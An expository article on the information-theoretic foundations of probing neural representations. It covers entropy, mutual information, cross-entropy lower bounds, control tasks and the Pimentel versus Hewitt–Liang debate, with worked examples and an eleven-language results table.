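# Information-Theoretic Foundations of Probing and Usable Information

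## Probes, entropy and mutual information

Probing is a method for studying what the internal states of a neural network contain. A researcher runs a trained network on a set of inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a separate, usually much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the inputs from those numbers alone. Much of the work on probing comes from natural language processing, where the networks are language models and the properties are linguistic, such as a word's part of speech or grammatical role.

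A probe is easy to run, but its score is hard to interpret, and researchers disagree about what quantity it measures. Most proposed answers draw on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

### How a probing experiment runs

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for the whole input or for each word in it. This vector is called a representation. In language models such as ELMo (2018) and BERT (2019), a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. This matters because a word's part of speech and grammatical role can also depend on the sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compare "love is blind" with "greed can blind love". "Love" is a noun in both, but it is the subject of the first sentence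 and the object of the second. "Blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. A vector that encoded only the word's identity would be the same in both sentences, so it could not distinguish these uses.

Write X for the input (a sentence with one word marked), Y for the property (the tag of that word) and R = φ(X) for the representation, where φ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical experiment. They took a trained ELMo and left its weights fixed. They fed it the sentences of the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and paired each word's vector from ELMo's first layer with the word's tag. On 39,832 training sentences they fitted a linear probe,

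$$q(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ar + b),$$

where training adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Then they counted how often the most probable tag was correct on sentences that the probe had not seen in training. It was correct 97.2% of the time.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to studies of word vectors from 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Early users took a good score as a sign of the representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable the property was, but Belinkov observes that they often left those words undefined. He also points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the network is trained,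 so a good result on any score doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

### Hewitt and Liang's question

Hewitt and Liang started the debate by asking whether a probe's 97.2% accuracy shows that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech, or only that the probe learned to tag words. A word's vector very probably reveals which word it is, and most words nearly always take the same tag. A probe could therefore learn to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb" (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025) without using anything the vector encodes about the word's role in its sentence.

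Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much a probe can memorize. The task assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and labels every occurrence of the word in the corpus with that tag. No representation can have encoded these arbitrary pairings beforehand, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them during its own training.

They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% on real tags but 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4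 points), so the two measures ranked the layers differently. One explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, which makes the identity of the word easier to access.

Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation. To memorize a tag for "walk", a probe must first recognize "walk" from its vector, and some vectors make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this directly and reports that control accuracy fell substantially under all three probing methods it compared when a random model replaced the trained one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends selectivity as the check on a high score and treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong, since selectivity can also rise because word identity has become harder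 to read from the vectors.

Selectivity is a difference between two percentages, so it does not measure how much information a vector reveals. Measuring that requires a unit of information.

### Information in bits

Take 1,000 tokens, that is, individual occurrences of words, half of them nouns and half verbs. Suppose, unrealistically, that the representation has only two possible values, a and b, and that they fall like this:

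| | R = a | R = b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Verb | 50 | 450 | 500 |

**Entropy** is the average number of bits needed to state Y when its distribution is known:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Two equally frequent labels give H(Y) = 1 bit, the information in one fair coin toss. Unequal frequencies lower the entropy, because always guessing the more frequent label is then right more than half the time. Pimentel and colleagues estimate the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits in a scheme of 16 tags, where equal frequencies would give 4 bits.

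**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once R is known:

$$H(Y \mid R) = \sum_r p(r)\,H(Y \mid R = r).$$

Among the 500 tokens with R = a, nouns make up 90% and verbs 10%, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. The percentages are reversed for the tokens with R = b, which gives the same uncertainty, so the average is also 0.469 bits.

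**Mutual information** is the difference between the two:

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

The mutual information here is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so seeing R removes a little over half of the uncertainty about the tag. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Information measures* list the basic properties of mutual information: it is symmetric in its two variables, never negative, and zero exactly when they are independent. Its definition puts no limit on the computation needed to predict Y from R.

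All of these quantities depend on the true distribution p, which a researcher with a finite corpus does not know. What the researcher has is a probe, which assigns its own probabilities q(y | r). **Cross-entropy** is the average negative log-probability that the probe gives to the correct label:

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y \mid R)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the true distribution of R and Y. This is also the usual quantity that training minimizes. Imagine a cautious probe that gives probability 0.7 to "noun" on seeing a, and 0.7 to "verb" on seeing b. It is right on 90% of tokens, and its cross-entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 0.637 bits.

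That is 0.168 bits more than the conditional entropy, and the excess has a name. The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** between the true distribution and the probe's is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

In the example it is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168 for either value of R. McCallum, in lecture slides on information theory, describes it as the bits one wastes by using a code designed for the wrong distribution. In general,

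$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\right].$$

Since the divergence is never negative, a probe's expected cross-entropy is never below the conditional entropy, so researchers can use it to derive a lower bound on mutual information. Overconfidence raises cross-entropy just as underconfidence does. A probe that assigns a probability of 0.99 where the first assigned 0.7 makes exactly the same mistakes but has a slightly higher cross-entropy, 0.677 bits.

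The last piece is a theorem, the **data-processing inequality**. For any function f,

$$I(Y; f(R)) \le I(Y;R),$$

with equality whenever f is one-to-one. If f merely swaps the names a and b, the 0.531 bits survive intact. If it sends both values to the same output, nothing is left. The theorem covers random processing as well: flip each value of R with probability 0.1 and the flipped version agrees with the tag on 82% of tokens, which leaves 0.320 bits. No processing step, however clever, raises the figure. Since each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network is a function of the layer before it, information about Y can only stay level or fall on the way up.

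### Why accuracy can mislead

Accuracy and bits tend to give similar results when labels are equally frequent, but they diverge when one label dominates. If 900 of the 1,000 tokens are nouns, a classifier that always predicts "noun" without looking at R scores 90%, the same accuracy as both probes above, yet its predictions carry zero bits about the tag. *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance* (1991) proposed an information score because class frequencies can make a completely uninformed classifier look accurate.

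Worse, accuracy can miss real information. Suppose that, among the same 900 nouns and 100 verbs, R = b on all the verbs and 180 of the nouns, and R = a on the other 720 nouns. Nouns still outnumber verbs among the b tokens, so predicting "noun" everywhere remains the most accurate policy, and R does not improve accuracy. Yet knowing R makes the tag certain for the 720 a tokens. The entropy of Y is 0.469 bits without R. With R, it is 0.940 bits on the b tokens and zero on the a tokens, for a weighted average of 0.263 bits. R therefore provides 0.206 bits of information about Y, about 44% of the original entropy.

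A classifier that predicted "verb" on every b would preserve those 0.206 bits but score 82%, eight points below the classifier that ignores R. In *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014) call this the accuracy paradox, meaning that a less accurate model may have greater predictive power. This matters for probing because some tags are much rarer than others, and a probe can gain a good deal of information on the rare ones while its accuracy barely changes.

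### What the score might measure

Reporting a probe's result in bits does not by itself establish what those bits measure. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* notes that nobody credits a camera with having learned image classification just because a neural network can learn to label its photographs. Yet such a network is formally a probe on the camera's output, and it may score very well.

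One answer is that a probe measures the information present in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing estimates the mutual information I(Y;R), and they call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy. If a probe can learn to recover the tag from the vector, the vector contains information about the tag. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. By this standard, the photograph contains at least as much information about its label as anything computed from it.

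Another answer is that a probe measures the information that a given decoder can use. Alain and Bengio had a similar idea. They noted that whether a picture shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and that the raw file already contains that bit, though no human could read it there quickly enough to act on it. In their experiments on ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the error of linear probes fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks of identical dimensions. By the data processing inequality, information about the class cannot grow from one full layer to the next, but its form came to suit a linear classifier better. The probes read each layer after averaging over image positions, which also discards some information, so the figures are not a clean measure of the layers themselves. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt adopts V-information, a theory built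 for this purpose, which counts only the information that a specified family of decoders can extract.

A probe could also measure how easily the property can be learned. Voita and Titov (2020), whose method Belinkov reviews, measure the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This length depends on the probe's complexity as well as its errors. A camera's pixels do badly on this measure, since a classifier needs many labelled photographs before it can do much with them. Hewitt and Liang found slight evidence of the same effect in language: smaller training sets made their part-of-speech probes more selective, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones.

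Ease of extraction is intuitive but hard to define. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make syntax easier to extract even where it adds no information. They point out that counting a probe's layers does not measure this ease, because a perceptron with a single hidden layer can approximate essentially any function if that layer is wide enough.

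## Probe cross-entropy as a bound on mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues propose treating probing as estimating mutual information. The true distribution is unknown, but a trained probe can still provide a lower bound, because I(Y;R) is at least the entropy of the labels minus the probe's expected cross-entropy.

### Deriving the bound

Let q be any probe that gives every label a non-zero probability, as a softmax does. Start from the definition of conditional entropy, multiply and divide by q inside the logarithm, and split the logarithm in two:

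$$
\begin{aligned}
H(Y \mid R) &= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(Y \mid R)\right] \\
&= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid R)\,q(Y \mid R)}{q(Y \mid R)}\right] \\
&= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y \mid R)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y \mid R)}{q(Y \mid R)}\right] \\
&= H_q(Y \mid R) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step averages log(p/q) over the labels for each vector r, which gives a KL divergence, and then averages that divergence over the vectors. Moving the averaged divergence to the other side of the equation gives the formula for the probe's expected cross-entropy.

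The divergence is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for every positive z:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) \le 0.$$

The final sum is at most zero because the probabilities in q, like those in p, add up to one. It follows that

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R),$$

with equality only when the probe's probabilities match the true ones for every vector that occurs. Nothing in the derivation depends on the probe's size or on how well it is trained. In the example of 500 nouns and 500 verbs, the cautious probe's cross-entropy of 0.637 bits gives a lower bound of 0.363 bits, which falls short of the true 0.531 by exactly the KL divergence.

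The inequality predates probing, and Barber and Agakov (2003) used it in *The IM Algorithm* to study communication over noisy channels. In one example, several mobile phones each send one bit to a base station, which receives the sum of their signals plus noise. Optimal decoding is computationally intractable in general, so they replaced it with a simple decoder q and computed a lower bound on the information transmitted. They could also adjust the encoder to raise the bound, whereas probing keeps the encoder frozen and fits only the decoder.

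The entropy of the transmitted bits was known exactly in that case, which is rare. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the bound is often impossible to evaluate because the entropy of the predicted variable is unknown. This is a serious obstacle when the variable is an image, but a small one for probing, where the variable is usually a label with a few dozen values.

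Part-of-speech tagging in English shows the calculation at work. Pimentel and colleagues ran sentences through the multilingual version of BERT and used a perceptron as the probe, each hidden layer half as wide as the one before. They trained 50 such probes of varying depth and width on 203,762 tokens and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. On 24,958 test tokens, its cross-entropy was 0.23 bits. Since the tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits,

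$$I(Y;R) \ge 3.61 - 0.23 = 3.38 \text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information cannot exceed H(Y) either, so if these estimates are right, the true value lies between 3.38 and 3.61 bits. The 0.23-bit gap is the probe's loss, which includes both the uncertainty about Y that remains given BERT's vectors and the error in the probe's probabilities. The loss alone cannot separate the two. The range is wider where data are scarce. For Marathi, with 2,997 training tokens, the loss was 0.76 bits and the entropy was 3.17 bits.

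### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues use the bound to overturn the advice that probes should be simple. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A probing study asks how much information about Y the representation R contains.
2. The right measure of that amount is I(Y;R).
3. Every probe gives a lower bound on I(Y;R), and in expectation no probe can overshoot it.
4. H(Y) is the same whichever probe one uses, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the bound closest to the truth.
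5. A researcher should therefore use the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex it is.

The heading of this passage, "Bigger Probes are Better", is stronger than the premises justify. The argument favours the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, not the highest accuracy, and with little training data that may well be a small probe.

They use the same reasoning to argue that Hewitt and Liang posed a false dichotomy between a representation encoding the task and a probe learning it. A probe's only information about the input is the vector. It can learn to predict tags on new sentences better than tag frequencies allow only if the vectors and tags are statistically dependent, and mutual information measures that dependence. Under this definition, learning the task from R is the same as finding that R encodes it.

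Hewitt and Liang had already stated the main objection. If a representation loses nothing of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. Give such a probe vectors that do no more than spell out the sentence, and it could turn itself into a complete part-of-speech tagger. Its low loss would then owe everything to the probe's own training. Their experiments also suggest that the extra capacity gains little on this task. When they cut the perceptron's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 points to 16.6. (They scored probes by accuracy, so these results leave open which perceptron would give the tighter bound.)

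Pimentel and colleagues accept that a powerful probe can do this but don't consider it a fault. They argue that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words. They also think the control task is a poor comparison, because "love" can never be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, and a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the task for every word in the training set.

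The two sides also interpret the same experiment differently. Hewitt and Liang's perceptron predicted parts of speech no better from ELMo's second layer than from its context-free word vectors, while their linear probe did better with the second layer. Hewitt and Liang took this as a reason to trust selective probes. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the perceptron was still too weak, and that the linear result shows only that the information may be more accessible in the second layer.

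But many researchers wanted to learn about accessibility. Their objection is to the second premise, that I(Y;R) is the right thing to measure, and not to the inequality. Using the best probe available, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, makes sense for finding out what could in principle be worked out from a vector. But the preference for powerful probes has no support without the second premise, and researchers have no reason to accept that premise if they want to know how much of the work the network has already done.

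### Two reasons for a low loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question with the same mathematics that Pimentel and colleagues used to dismiss it. They replace H(Y | R) with H(Y) − I(Y;R), which splits the probe's loss into three parts:

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\right].$$

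The labels alone determine H(Y), so a low loss can come from a representation with high mutual information or from a probe with a small KL divergence, meaning one that has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz match these two sources to the two halves of Hewitt and Liang's question, and think it matters whether the original network or the probe learned the task.

The two causes can offset each other, as the example of nouns and verbs shows. The representation R carried 0.531 bits about the tag, and the copy with randomly flipped values carried 0.320. A perfect probe on the copy has a loss of 1 − 0.320 + 0 = 0.680 bits. The overconfident probe on R, which always gave its preferred tag a probability of 0.99, has a loss of 1 − 0.531 + 0.208 = 0.677 bits. The losses are almost equal, though R carries two-thirds more information about the tag.

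Zhu and Rudzicz are right that a difference between two losses is ambiguous, but the decomposition does not support the stronger worry that a probe might supply information the vectors lack. Since the divergence cannot be negative, the expected loss cannot fall below H(Y | R), however much the probe learns. If the vectors were independent of the tags, I(Y;R) would be zero and the expected loss would be at least H(Y) for a probe of any size. The 3.38 bits for English are therefore evidence about BERT's vectors, whether or not the probe is thought of as having learned to tag. But we cannot conclude from them that another representation with a higher loss contains less information. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend comparing each probe with a control before choosing one, because the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two causes.

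### Errors in estimating the bound

The inequality holds for expectations under the true distribution. A published estimate comes from a finite corpus and an imperfectly trained probe, so it can be above or below the true bound.

One source of error is the estimate of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues put the observed tag frequencies from a treebank into the entropy formula, which tends to underestimate entropy when data are sparse. *InfoTaxa* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and Petersson, 2026), a study of insect photographs, applies the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for K observed classes and N examples. The correction is about 0.0004 bits for 16 tags and 24,958 tokens, and about 0.07 bits for the 4,363 species and 47,260 specimens in *InfoTaxa*. Underestimating the entropy errs on the safe side because it makes the bound too cautious.

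Overestimating H(Y) does more damage. A researcher might replace the entropy with the cross-entropy of a second model that predicts the labels without seeing R. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that a difference between two cross-entropies is neither a lower nor an upper bound. For example, if the second model used tag frequencies from a corpus with 80% nouns to predict the 500 nouns and 500 verbs, its cross-entropy would be 1.322 bits, although the labels have an entropy of one bit. Subtracting the loss of a perfect probe, 0.469 bits, would then give an estimate of 0.853 bits, well above the true 0.531. McAllester and Stratos still recommend the method as an estimate without a guarantee when mutual information is large, since they show that guaranteed lower bounds then need impractically many samples.

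The test set adds sampling error. An average over N tokens approaches the expected cross-entropy as N grows, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as much data. A lucky sample can put the measured loss below the conditional entropy, and the supposed lower bound then exceeds the true mutual information. In a small test set, a single token can also have a large effect on the average, because logarithmic loss has no maximum. A probe that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.0001 incurs a loss of 13.3 bits on that token. Among the 412 test tokens for Marathi, one such mistake would raise the average loss by 0.03 bits.

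A large probe can memorize the labels of its training data and reach a loss near zero there. That loss gives no valid bound on mutual information, so the loss must be measured on data the probe has not seen. On new data, an overfitted probe often assigns too high a probability to its predictions, which loosens the bound. For example, if a probe for the nouns and verbs gives each predicted tag a probability of 0.9999 and is still right on 90% of tokens, its cross-entropy is 1.33 bits and its lower bound is −0.33 bits. This bound is valid but useless, since mutual information is never negative. Lowering the probability to 0.9 would raise the bound to the full 0.531 bits without changing any predictions. Barber and Agakov also obtained negative bounds in a few of their trials and left them out of their plot.

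Ranking representations by their bounds is also a mistake. In Basque, Pimentel and colleagues measured a loss of 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 bits with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore the sentence. Subtracting these losses from the entropy of 3.17 bits gives bounds of 2.81 bits for BERT and 2.88 for fastText. But if BERT gives every word in every sentence a distinct vector, as they assume, one could in principle recover the word from its BERT vector and look up its fastText vector. By the data-processing inequality, BERT must then carry at least as much information as fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's lower bound to limited training data, which left the BERT probe with the larger KL divergence.

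Poole and colleagues note that even when the entropy is unknown, one can use the bound to compare how much information different variables carry about the same target. The Basque result shows that such a comparison is reliable only to the extent that the gaps between the bounds and the true values are similar. These gaps are unknown, and they are least likely to be similar when one representation is harder to decode than the other.

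### Recent uses and disputes

Researchers outside linguistics now use the bound routinely. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) applies it to networks that process noisy speech. A probe predicts the phoneme, the basic unit of sound, from each layer's vectors, and its cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information for every layer and noise level. Earlier methods in speech research had to cluster the vectors and count how often each cluster occurred with each phoneme. The probe avoids clustering, but a layer with a higher bound does not necessarily hold more information. If a layer's bound falls as noise increases, the layer may have lost information about the phoneme, or may hold it in a form that is harder for the probe to use.

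Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ask whether photographs of insects contain enough information to identify the species. They compare a probe on image vectors with one that also receives vectors computed from the insect's DNA. Adding DNA lowers the loss on unseen specimens by 1.99 bits. They describe this as a gain in prediction rather than an exact measure of the information that DNA adds, because each loss contains its own unknown error. They also subtract the image bound from a bound for DNA alone, but they treat the result only as supporting evidence, because the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound.

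*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) studies whether networks keep track of which features belong to which object, and gives a theorem on how a probe's loss approximates conditional entropy. According to the paper, the approximation in practice requires training to convergence, suitable regularization (methods that limit overfitting) and a good family of probes. The property being probed is a list of n yes-or-no values, which has 2ⁿ possible forms, too many for one classifier. The solution is to predict each value in turn from the vector and all earlier values, then add up the losses. The KL divergences also add up, so a small error at each step can make the total bound loose.

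*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, uses the idea more loosely, treating the performance of a logistic-regression probe as an approximation to mutual information. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, not their probabilities, so the cross-entropy bound doesn't apply to it. Logistic regression can also miss information that a more flexible probe would find. AUC scores can show that a linear classifier can use one layer more easily than another, but they don't show that the layer has more mutual information with the labels.

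In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) still measured mutual information but used a neural estimator instead of a classifier. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also avoids probes, because a probe's loss depends on how much the target varies as well as on the information the target shares with the representation. A probe may make no errors on one property and many on another, which would wrongly suggest that the representation contains more information about the first. In Zhu and Rudzicz's terms, this is the effect of H(Y). For example, a label that never varies gives zero loss even though it shares no information with the representation.

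The criticism is fair when researchers report only the loss, but subtracting the loss from the property's entropy answers much of it. In English, Pimentel and colleagues found a loss of 0.45 bits for dependency labels (the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on), about twice the 0.23 bits for parts of speech. But dependency labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits, so the vectors carry at least 4.03 bits about them. The vectors can carry at most 3.61 bits about parts of speech, which is the entropy of those tags. Sampling error aside, the vectors therefore carry more information about dependency labels than about parts of speech. The subtraction does not remove the KL divergence, however, which may well be larger for a more complicated property.

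Other recent work no longer claims to measure Shannon mutual information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, trains decoders to reconstruct a network's input from its layers and reports the result as relative to the decoder, in the sense of V-information.

Mao, Yu and colleagues, including Zhu, give a reason for such a retreat in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which treats Hewitt and Liang's question as still open. When a mathematical problem X has a single correct answer Y, H(Y | X) is zero, so in Shannon's sense the problem already contains all the information about its answer. Asking whether training adds more may therefore not be useful, but training can change a model's ability to compute the answer. They compared two checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of the language model OLMo, both of which solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic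 problems. After the same further training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. The amount of information in the problems was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

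## Measuring information beyond the identity of the word

The 3.38 bits that multilingual BERT's vectors carry about English part-of-speech tags include whatever can be guessed from the word alone. For example, "the" is nearly always a determiner, so a vector that only identified the word would still provide most of this information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore use what they call a control function to measure how much a vector reveals about the tag beyond what the word reveals.

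### Control functions and the gain

A control function c takes a representation R and returns a version with some of its information removed. The control functions in this experiment remove information about the sentence context and keep the identity of the word. They first recover the word from its contextual vector, which is possible in principle if no two occurrences share a vector, and then look up a fixed vector for that word in a table, so "love" gets the same vector in every sentence. In practice, recovering the word is unnecessary because it is already in the corpus.

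By the data-processing inequality, c(R) has at most as much information about the tag as R. The difference is the **gain**:

$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R).$$

The gain equals the conditional mutual information I(Y;R | c(R)), the information R adds for someone who already has c(R). The proof takes two lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I(Y;R \mid c(R)) &= H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R, c(R)) \\
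&= H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows because c(R) is computed from R, so anyone who has R learns nothing more from c(R).

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 tokens contains 250 of "dog", always a noun, 250 of "eat", always a verb, and 500 of "love", half nouns and half verbs. The tags have an entropy of one bit. The word determines the tag for half of the tokens and leaves one bit of uncertainty for the other half, so H(Y | c(R)) is 0.5 bits. If the contextual vectors determine every tag, H(Y | R) is zero and the gain is 0.5 bits.

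### Why an estimated gain can be negative

The true entropies are unknown, so Pimentel and colleagues train one probe on R and another on c(R), and subtract the first loss from the second:

$$\hat{G} = H_q(Y \mid c(R)) - H_q(Y \mid R).$$

Each loss exceeds the true conditional entropy by its own expected KL divergence. Writing these as KL_R for the probe on the representation and KL_c for the probe on the control,

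$$G = \hat{G} + \mathrm{KL}_R - \mathrm{KL}_c.$$

The true gain is never negative, but the estimate is negative whenever KL_R exceeds KL_c by more than the gain. In the example, suppose the control probe is perfect, with a loss of 0.5 bits, while the probe on R is badly trained and has a loss of 0.6 bits. The estimated gain is then −0.1 bits, although the true gain is 0.5 bits. The estimate can also be too high. If the probe on R were perfect and the control probe had a loss of 0.9 bits, the estimated gain would be 0.9 bits.

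Since neither divergence can be negative, dropping one at a time gives a pair of bounds:

$$\hat{G} - \mathrm{KL}_c \;\le\; G \;\le\; \hat{G} + \mathrm{KL}_R.$$

Pimentel and colleagues use these bounds to justify the estimate. The lower bound is H(Y | c(R)) − H_q(Y | R), which rises as the probe on R improves. The upper bound is H_q(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R), which falls as the control probe improves. The two probes share no parameters, so a researcher can narrow the interval by training each separately to the lowest loss it will reach. Researchers cannot calculate either bound, however, because each contains an unknown entropy.

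One weaker bound is easy to calculate, though. H(Y | R) cannot be below zero, so the gain cannot exceed the control probe's loss.

### The eleven-language experiment

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using tags and dependency labels from the Universal Dependencies treebanks. Where BERT splits a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. For dependency labels, they gave the probe the word's vector concatenated with the vector of the word it depends on. They again based each estimate on the best of 50 perceptrons, whose settings they chose by random search.

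The two main controls were fastText, whose word vectors were pretrained on a large body of text, and one-hot encoding, which gives each word an arbitrary vector that the probe has to learn from the treebank.

They also counted how often each word took each tag, and used those frequencies to compute how much uncertainty about the tag remains once the word is known. The table lists this figure as "ambiguity" and gives the gains over fastText in bits.

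| Language | Training tokens (tags) | Ambiguity of tags | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.48 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.29 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.26 | +0.16 | +0.55 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.16 | −0.03 | +0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.14 | +0.27 | +0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.13 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.09 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
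| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.08 | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.07 | −0.00 | +0.23 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.06 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.06 | −0.06 | +0.10 |

For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Its gain in English was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy, and its largest gain was 8.8%, in Korean. For dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in every language, but its largest gain, in English, was 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

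The percentages understate the gains because they are shares of the labels' total entropy, most of which the word itself accounts for. On English dependency labels, the loss was 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT, so BERT removed more than half of what context could have removed.

The estimated gain over one-hot vectors can be much larger than the true gain. A one-hot vector identifies the word, so the true gain cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. The fastText probe's loss is an upper bound on that uncertainty. In Turkish, this loss was 0.23 bits, but the estimated gain was 0.52 bits. The estimate exceeds the bound in eight of the eleven languages. One-hot vectors give a probe no information about words missing from the training data, so the probe's error on the one-hot control inflates the estimated gain.

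### Why the gains were small

Pimentel and colleagues' explanation is that part-of-speech tagging needs little context. The ambiguity figures support this, although they are underestimates, since a word that occurs only once in a treebank looks unambiguous. This may partly explain why the Korean gain of 0.27 bits is larger than the 0.14 bits of ambiguity that context is supposed to resolve. In a follow-up, *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found that looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training set tags 86% of English tokens correctly.

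"Pareto Probing" called for harder tasks and tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find which word in the sentence each word depends on. It scored each representation by the accuracy its probes reached across a range of probe complexity. BERT scored higher than fastText in four of the five languages tested, including English (0.57 against 0.40), and slightly lower in Marathi, which has the smallest treebank.

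However, a task that needs no context would have a true gain of zero, and six of the estimates are below zero. Sampling error aside, a negative estimate means the probe failed to extract information that BERT's vectors contain. In Turkish, the BERT probe's divergence must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's.

Part of the difficulty may be identifying the word, which fastText supplies directly but a probe has to infer from BERT's representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this step is not trivial in newer models. It reports that its linear probes recover the input token very well from the earliest layers, less well further up, and somewhat better again in later layers. A more powerful probe might not have helped, since *Pareto Probing* found that simple perceptrons tag about as accurately as complex ones.

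The remaining explanation for the negative gains is the one Pimentel and colleagues give, the size of the training sets. Estimating a gain also takes more data than estimating a single loss. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that subtracting a control task's result from a probe's doubles the guaranteed margin of error, and the same reasoning applies to a gain. Restoring the original margin would typically take four times as much data.

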